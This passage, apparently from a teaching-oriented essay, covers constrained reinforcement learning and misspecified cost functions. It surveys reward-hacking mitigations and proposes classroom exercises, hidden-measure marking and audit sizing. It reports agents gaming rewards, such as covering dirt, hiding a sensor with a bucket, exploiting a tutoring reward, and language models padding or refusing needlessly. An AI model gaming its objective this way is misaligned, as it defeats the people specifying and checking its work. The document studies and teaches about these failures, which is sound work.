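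The policy-training method most similar to coverage control comes from Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They start with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and assume that the proxy reward correlates with the true reward in the situations that policy encounters. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy until the true reward falls below the base policy's. To prevent it, they penalise the chi-squared divergence between the new policy's occupancy measure and the base policy's, the same divergence that equals C − 1 above.

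The penalty has to be stronger when the correlation r is weaker. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the penalty's strength as proportional to √(1 − r²), which is 0.44 when r is 0.9 and 0.87 when r is 0.5. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the penalised objective gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. In simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-sugar control, and in RLHF, their penalty on the occupancy measure led to higher true reward than the usual penalty on the policy's choice of actions.

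### Learned constraints against reward hacking

Laidlaw and colleagues also object that constraints only move the specification problem. But constraints can work well in training when they describe the problem correctly. *MC-CPO* (2026) reports that an agent trained without a constraint in a tutoring environment almost always chose the action that exploited the reward. Training with a constraint reduced the probability of that action to nearly zero and lowered the agent's engagement reward from 0.999 to 0.600. Filtering the unconstrained agent's actions only during evaluation did not change its training, so it still learned to prefer the exploit.

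The problem is harder when the constraint is learned. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) limited the reward scores themselves. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) limited the part of a reward that they had linked to hacking. LARA, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, limits the average of a learned cost when selecting responses.

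| Method | What sets the limit | Error that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained RLHF | The score at which an independent evaluation starts to fall | The limit is too high, or the evaluation is wrong |
| IR3 | A share of the original hacking score, typically 10–20% | Nobody has labelled examples of the exploit |
| LARA | A budget that the designer chooses | A harmful response has a low learned cost |

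Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. Two reward models scored how closely a reply matched a reference answer in wording and in intent. As each score rose, results on an independent evaluation improved at first and then got worse. The researchers used these turning points as targets and trained the model to reach them while staying as close as possible to its original behaviour. This gave better final evaluation results than ordinary training with fixed weights on the two scores, but raising the targets by 10% made the results worse.

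Finding the targets required access to the evaluation that the reward models were supposed to approximate. That evaluation was an average of other automatic text measures, which is much cheaper than asking people. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later used the method as a baseline and again set the target with a stronger "gold" model. In both cases, the constraint depends on an evaluation measure that is no longer completely hidden, because it helps to set the target.

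Beigi and colleagues begin with a language model that has already learned to exploit its reward. They reconstruct the reward from changes in the model's behaviour and break it into many small features, such as signs of padding or needless refusal. The features that contribute unusually strongly in known examples of reward hacking form a hacking score. The model then trains on the remaining features, while a Lagrange multiplier keeps the average hacking score under a limit.

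Constraining the features linked to reward hacking reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.8%, while the model still refused about 90% of harmful ones. A fixed penalty on the same features did slightly better, at 8.2%, so most of the benefit seems to come from identifying the features rather than from the constraint. The method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking. If none of them shows a particular exploit, the features linked to it can stay in the "clean" reward, and further training may strengthen them.

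LARA ranks responses by r − λc, where r is the learned reward and c the learned cost. It chooses λ on a small set of prompts, which is easy because the expected learned cost never rises as λ increases. This guarantee applies only to the learned cost. Suppose a safe response has a reward of 2 and a cost of 0, and a harmful response has a reward of 1.5 and a mistaken cost of −1. The safe response ranks higher when λ is 0. When λ is 0.6, the value LARA chose for a small Llama model, the harmful response scores 2.1 and the safe one 2. Raising λ can therefore amplify an error in the cost model even when the reward model ranks the two responses correctly.

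The experiments leave some doubt about how much λ improves safety in practice. Scores from separate learned reward and cost models changed clearly as λ rose from 0 to 0.6, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness hardly changed. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* attributes this discrepancy to GPT-4o-mini, whose two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models' scores. A judge that mixes helpfulness with harmlessness might well miss a trade-off between them. However, a low correlation doesn't show that the learned models measure harm accurately, and human ratings of the same responses would be a better test.

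## Exercises, lessons and marking that test the cost function

Even experts often fail to write down what they want an agent to do. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), gave 30 experienced practitioners a task on a 4-by-4 grid, where an agent should spend as little time hungry as possible but can't eat while it is thirsty. Each practitioner chose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings. In 53% of cases, the best policy under the chosen reward differed significantly from what the practitioner intended. The experts typically treated the reward as a rating of each situation on its own, but the algorithm adds up rewards over the whole episode.

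A student can easily make the same mistake with a cost function. Suppose the student assigns a cost of 0.5 to a near miss and 1 to a collision, perhaps meaning only that collisions are worse. A budget of 10 per episode then allows ten collisions or twenty near misses.

Some courses already teach students to look for such errors in rewards. Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, for a course at the University of Texas at Austin, covers how to find misalignment in a reward function and how trial and error or discounting can cause it. A teacher can cover cost functions in the same way in 15 minutes of a lecture, one laboratory session or a three-week module.

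### Three ways to change a course

A 15-minute addition to Poupart's lecture on constrained learning fits best after the slides on Lagrangian relaxation, because by then students know that the multiplier responds only to the training cost. They spend five minutes on the first two questions of Exercise 1 and seven on the three routes in Exercise 2. In the last three minutes, each student writes down one harm that the lecture's self-driving car could cause without a collision, and a measurement that would reveal it. For example, the car might force a cyclist off the road without touching them, which a side camera could record.

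The lecturer can make room by dropping three slides. One repeats ordinary PPO, which has no cost function, and the other two develop a penalty method students can read about later. The class still sees one complete constrained algorithm.

Correcting one of the remaining slides is a good warm-up exercise. The slide adds the multiplier times the excess cost to the objective instead of subtracting it. With a multiplier of 2, a cost of 12 and a budget of 8, the policy would gain 8 for breaking its constraint. The pseudocode on the next slide has the right sign.

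A two-hour laboratory session can use the cleaning gridworld from Exercise 3.

| Minutes | What students do |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | Read the rules of the gridworld and list every way to raise the sensor count |
| 20–35 | Remove one cost term and hand in a written prediction |
| 35–80 | Train the agents, and work through Exercise 1 by hand while they wait |
| 80–105 | Compare the results with the prediction and with the best possible policy |
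| 105–120 | Write half a page on whether the cost or the training is at fault |

The longest run in Osei's experiment is 800 episodes of 40 steps with a small network, which should finish on an ordinary laptop in the time available. The session would replace one in which students compare the learning curves of two constrained algorithms.

A three-week module has room for all four exercises and for a proper evaluation.

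| Week | In class | What students produce | What makes way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linear programs, multipliers, Exercises 1 and 2 | Solved problems and a first account of a cost function | Lyapunov and reachability methods |
| 2 | Exercise 3 | A prediction, training logs and a diagnosis | Implementing a second constrained algorithm |
| 3 | Exercise 4, hidden evaluation and audit sizes | A final policy and a revised account | Some refinements of deep Q-networks |

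At two lectures a week, the module takes six lectures. A course like Poupart's already has one on constraints, so the lecturer would have to make room for the other five. Bista devotes a whole chapter to refinements of the deep Q-network, and a lecturer could set part of such a unit as reading. Students would still lose some material, so the module suits a course that already gives several lectures to safety.

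### Exercise 1: a feasible policy that does too much harm

In Bista's exercise, students are given two policies and a fixed budget, and must identify which policy is feasible and which one ordinary reinforcement learning would prefer. The book's licence allows teachers to adapt the problem if they give credit. This version adds a third policy, Careful, and a column showing each policy's true harm.

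| Policy | Reward | Training cost | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 90 | 12 | 12 |
| Quiet | 70 | 5 | 20 |
| Careful | 60 | 7 | 7 |

The budget is still 8, and the designer will accept at most 8 units of true harm.

1. *Which policies are feasible, and which are acceptable?* Quiet and Careful are feasible. Only Careful is acceptable.
2. *Which single policy does a constrained algorithm choose?* Quiet, because it earns 70 and Careful earns 60.
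3. *What if the agent can choose a policy at random for each episode?* It runs Fast in 3/7 of episodes and Quiet in the rest. The reward is 78.6, the training cost is exactly 8, and the true harm is 16.6.
4. *What happens if a worried designer lowers the budget to 5?* The agent always runs Quiet, and the true harm rises to 20.
5. *Does any budget or multiplier make the agent prefer Careful?* No. Careful has a lower reward and a higher training cost than Quiet, so r − λc is lower for every multiplier λ from zero up.
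6. *What correction does the cost need?* Quiet needs another 15 units. The agent then runs Fast in 20% of episodes and Careful in 80%, for a reward of 66 and a true harm of 8.

Students who answer question 1 by calling Quiet "safe" have missed the point of the exercise. Question 5 is the hardest.

A second of Bista's exercises can be extended with one more line. An action has a reward advantage of 3 and a cost advantage of 0.8, and the multiplier is 2, so its score is 3 − 2 × 0.8 = 1.4. If the true harm advantage is 2, the score should be 3 − 2 × 2 = −1. Training with the faulty cost therefore makes the action more likely when it should become less likely.

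### Exercise 2: the route that the cost misses

Students receive a floor plan, a list of the robot's sensors, and the reward and training cost of each of the three delivery routes. They do not see the true harm. They find the best policy within the budget of 0.2, by hand or with a linear program, and then choose one route to inspect.

The best feasible policy sends 80% of trips through the laboratory, so C is the route to inspect. The sensor list also shows that the robot had no way to record damage there. B is the wrong choice because the cost on that route is already correct.

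Students then work out how many trips an inspector should watch. The probability that at least one of three random trips by the trained policy passes through the laboratory is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. The inspection must take place after training, because the unconstrained robot never enters the laboratory.

A longer class can also compare the cost with a person's judgement. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score for how well a reward function agrees with someone's ranking of whole trajectories, and the same formula works for costs. Let P be the number of pairs that the person and the cost put in the same order, and Q the number they put in opposite orders. T₁ counts the pairs that tie only under the cost, and T₂ those that tie only in the person's ranking. The score is

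σ = (P − Q) / √( (P + Q + T₁)(P + Q + T₂) )

σ ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Suppose someone who knows about the experiment ranks A as safest, with B and C equally harmful, while the training cost ranks A and C as equal and B as worse. A is safer than B in both rankings. A and C tie only in the cost's ranking, and B and C tie only in the person's. Each ranking therefore has two untied pairs, so σ = 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.5.

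If the list contains only A and B, σ is 1, and the cost looks perfect. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* therefore recommends trajectories that show clearly different behaviour. In its test environment, scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200, so the ranking need not take long. But even with varied trajectories, a judge who doesn't know about the experiment ranks C equal to A, and σ is again 1.

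### Exercise 3: remove a cost and predict the exploit

Osei's cleaning robot has one cost for covering dirt and another for still carrying dirt when the episode ends. The code is public. Each group removes one of the two costs and, before training the robot, hands in a prediction of what it will do.

| Cost removed | Expected exploit | Most units it can hide per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Covering dirt | Cover every unit | 4 |
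| Carrying undelivered dirt | Pick up a last unit and keep it | 1 |

A good answer explains that the robot would cover dirt, even though delivering it also earns 1 per unit, because delivering takes longer. If a trip to the bin adds six steps, the next unit's reward is discounted to 0.95⁶, or about 74%, of its value without the trip.

After training, students rearrange Osei's identity to calculate how much the missing cost hid:

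uncharged units = gain in proxy reward − true reward − remaining cost

If the sensor count rises by 4, the robot delivers 1 unit, and the remaining cost is 0, then the robot covered 3 units. The marker should give full credit for a wrong prediction if the student explains afterwards why it failed.

Osei reports neither of these runs, so the table contains predictions. They may be wrong, because the demonstrations of honest cleaning could keep the robot from finding the exploit. Every group should therefore also train a robot with each cost, keeping all other settings the same. The result of one run can be due to luck, but if 12 pairs of students each use a different random seed, the class can compare 12 runs of each version.

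Students also need to tell a bad objective from bad training, since both can produce the same behaviour. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) demonstrates this with a browser-based tool and a 50-minute lesson plan. An agent on a 5-by-5 grid earns 10 for reaching a goal eight steps away and loses 0.1 for each step before that. Two pits end the episode, normally with a penalty of 10, which students change to a reward.

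| Reward for the pit | Value of going to the pit | Value of going to the goal | Best policy | What the agent learned in 10 runs out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | Goal | Pit |
| 20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | Pit | Pit |

With a pit reward of 20, the agent maximises its reward by entering the pit, so the error is in the reward. With a pit reward of 5, going to the goal is still the best policy, but the pit is nearer and ends the episode, so the agent rarely discovers anything better. The best policy switches from the goal to the pit at a pit reward of about 7.8. Jueng at first mistook the second case for reward hacking, and now recommends that classes compute the best policy before they diagnose the agent.

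The cleaning gridworld is small enough for the same check. Each of the four dirty cells can be dirty, covered or empty, the robot can be in any of 25 cells, and it either carries dirt or doesn't. That makes at most 3⁴ × 25 × 2 = 4,050 states, so a short program can find the best policy by working backwards from step 40. If the trained robot scores as well as this policy on the training objective and still covers dirt, the cost function is misspecified. If it scores much worse, the students should train it properly before drawing conclusions about the cost function.

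### Exercise 4: a one-page account of a cost function

In the last exercise, students describe a cost function to someone who has to live with the robot. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2022) provides a longer template with six parts, from basic details of the system to plans for maintaining it. Designers list the measures in the reward and, separately, any "oversight metrics" that they monitor but leave out of the reward, with their reasons. They also record how they measure each quantity, whom the system affects, how people can contest its decisions and what would trigger a revision.

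A class can manage one page. This is a model answer for the delivery robot.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm to limit | Injuries to people, and damage to property or work, on any route |
| Training cost | 1 for each trip on which the bumper registers a contact |
| Sensor | Front bumper, which misses knocks from the side and all vibration |
| Known omissions | Route A: checked and harmless. Route C: nobody has asked the laboratory |
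| Budget | 0.2 per trip, with no estimate of injuries behind it |
| Measure kept out of training | Monthly damage reports from the hall and the laboratory |
| Who can revise it | The building's safety officer, at the request of anyone who works on a route |
| What triggers a revision | A damage report, a new sensor, or a large change in how often the robot uses a route |
| Change log | 3 March: added a provisional cost of 1 for route C |

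The trigger about route use matters because the constraint itself moves the robot from the hall to the laboratory. An account written before training and never revisited would not include that change.

Students then exchange pages. Each reader has ten minutes to find a harm that the account leaves out, and the author responds in the change log. Marks should go to omissions that someone could check, such as "nobody has asked the laboratory about vibration". A sentence like "there may be unforeseen risks" should earn no marks, because it applies to every cost function.

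### Scores that rely on the training cost

Ray and colleagues recommend three measures for Safety Gym: the average return, the average total cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. An agent that breaks the constraint ranks below every agent that meets it. Of two agents that meet it after equally long training, one ranks above the other if it does better on return or cost rate and no worse on the other measure.

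All the safety measures here use the training cost. Suppose two delivery robots had the same cost rate during training. One now sends 80% of its trips through the laboratory, and the other mostly takes the long way round. Both meet the budget, but the robot that uses the laboratory earns more reward, so the ranking rule ranks it higher even though it does five times as much harm. These measures work well for comparing algorithms on a given cost, but a teacher who marks with them gives extra credit for exploiting whatever the cost leaves out.

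*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) scores agents on a performance function that they never see. In one environment, an agent has to push a box aside to reach a goal. Its reward depends only on reaching the goal quickly, but the performance function also subtracts 5 if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it is in a corner, where the agent can't push it back. In another, an agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered, and can make them all look watered by putting a bucket over its head. The two standard algorithms trained in these environments earned high rewards in both but scored poorly on the hidden function. *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017) explains the idea in a few pages that students can read before class.

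Only one of the nine environments in "AI Safety Gridworlds" gives the agent a safety constraint, and that constraint is correct. A robot has to cross an island without touching water, and it receives its exact distance to the nearest water. The environment tests safe exploration, so its hidden performance function is the same as the reward. Neither of the algorithms tested could use the constraint, and both stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning.

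A teacher has to combine the two designs to test a wrong cost function. For example, the island could have a bird's nest on the driest path. The agent's constraint would still cover only water, and the hidden measure would count broken eggs.

Safety Gym can serve the same purpose in a longer project. It reports a separate cost for each kind of object the designer has constrained. A teacher can switch on the cost for vases, train the agent only on the cost for hazardous areas, and keep the vase cost for marking. This works only if the learning code does not use the combined cost that Safety Gym also reports, which includes the vase cost. The first constrained level of the box-pushing task has a pillar that the agent can hit without adding to the cost. This pillar would work as well as the vases.

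### Marking with a hidden measure

Marking with a hidden measure takes four steps:

1. The teacher gives students the training cost, a floor plan and a sensor list, and tells them that the marker will measure at least one harm that the cost omits.
2. Students submit a policy, a one-page account of the cost and a prediction of where the policy is most likely to do unrecorded harm.
3. After the deadline, the marker runs each policy on new layouts and measures its true harm and its task performance.
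4. The teacher releases the hidden measure and the logs, and students revise their accounts.

Leike and colleagues admit that it can seem unfair to judge an agent on something it never observed. Students can read a floor plan and ask questions, but a careful reader must still be able to suspect the hidden harm from the material. Luck still affects the results, so a sensible split might be 30% of the marks for true harm, 20% for the task, and 50% for the account and the prediction.

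The marker should score harm and task performance separately. The performance function in *AI Safety Gridworlds* combines them, so an agent that does nothing can score lower than one that reaches its goal unsafely. In a class, a combined score would let a robot make up for broken vases by being very fast. Setting a limit on harm and a minimum for task performance rules out both the reckless robot and the one that never moves.

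Students should not see the hidden score before the deadline. If the scores are exact, a student can submit "always A", "always B" and "always C" and learn from the scores alone the harm of every route, and therefore of every mixture. The student can then use the hidden measure as a second training cost. Leike and colleagues make the same point about researchers, and say that training an agent by peeking at the performance function would not be progress.

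If the scores are noisy, students who can submit repeatedly can keep a lucky score. Suppose a policy does harm in 10% of episodes and the marker tests it on 20 episodes. The probability that the test shows no harm is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A student who submits 20 such policies has a 93% chance of at least one perfect score.

Teachers also need a new hidden harm each year, because last year's students will talk.

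### How many clean episodes an audit needs

Rare harms need far more than 20 test episodes. If a policy does harm in a share p of episodes, and the episodes are independent, then n episodes in a row are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

After n clean episodes, an auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below about 3/n.

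| Harm rate to rule out | Clean episodes needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Ruling out a harmful-episode rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes if none is harmful and about 4,700 if one is. Tetteh and Fleming studied rare high costs with an evaluation of 100 episodes, which can rule out only rates above about 3%, even if none of the episodes is harmful.

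In the cleaning gridworld, 3,000 episodes take only 120,000 steps. A physical robot that needs five minutes per episode would take 250 hours to run them, so students may have to report a weaker bound. They should write "below 1%, from 300 clean episodes" and avoid the word "safe".

The rule depends on several conditions that students often have reason to doubt:

- **Variety.** Osei's final policy doesn't act at random, and the layout never changes, so 3,000 episodes would be 3,000 copies of the same one. The marker has to vary the layout.
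- **One policy.** If ten students each run 300 clean episodes of their own policies, each policy has a bound of 1%. Adding the episodes together does not give any of them a bound of 0.1%.
- **Detection.** If an inspector notices only half of the harmful episodes, at random, the audit needs twice as many clean episodes for the same bound. If the measure can't detect the harm at all, no number is enough.
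- **Similar conditions.** The bound applies to the kind of episode in the test. A robot tested at night could have a very different harm rate during the day.

Leike and colleagues also warn, more generally, that tests can show that a problem exists but can't prove that it doesn't.

### Whether such lessons work

A brief search found no study of whether teaching students about wrong cost functions changes what they do. Jueng checked that the browser tool runs the algorithm correctly and its demonstrations are repeatable, but left a classroom study for later. The nearest evidence that people need such lessons comes from Booth and colleagues, who studied experts choosing rewards.

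A department could test the laboratory session with two sections of the same course. One section would attend the session, and the other would spend the same two hours on a second constrained algorithm. Some weeks later, all the students would receive an unfamiliar task whose cost function omits a harm. The main result would be the share of students in each section who ask for a measurement that could reveal the harm. If the session raised that share from 30% to 60%, a trial with about 42 students per section would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

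The trial should also test how well both groups can implement and debug a constrained algorithm, so that it measures what the lesson displaces as well as what it adds.

### The time it takes from algorithms

Lecturers may reasonably object that students need these hours for algorithms. Students who can't train a policy will struggle in a job training them, and diagnosing a bad cost also takes technical skill. For example, in Jueng's grid with a pit reward of 5, a student who knew about misspecified rewards but not about exploration would probably blame the reward.

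This is a good argument for teaching one constrained algorithm properly before any of the exercises, but a weaker one for teaching a second and third. Bista points readers to OmniSafe and Safety-Gymnasium, which supply standard implementations and tasks. An engineer who needs another algorithm can therefore often download one, but can't download a cost function that records the harms in a particular building.

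Students also use the algorithms in these exercises when they solve linear programs, calculate multipliers, train a deep Q-network and compare it with an exact optimum they compute. Some existing assignments need only one more question to test the cost function. Bista has students log how often a safety filter overrides the policy, and asks what it means if the rate does not fall during training. A teacher can also ask what it means if the rate does fall. The policy may have learned to act safely, or to do harm where the filter never intervenes.

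A lecturer can reasonably try the 15-minute addition now because it takes so little course time. The laboratory session replaces one comparison of learning curves with another experiment on the same kind of agent. The three-week module is harder to justify while nobody has measured what students gain from it, especially for students who plan to do research on algorithms.
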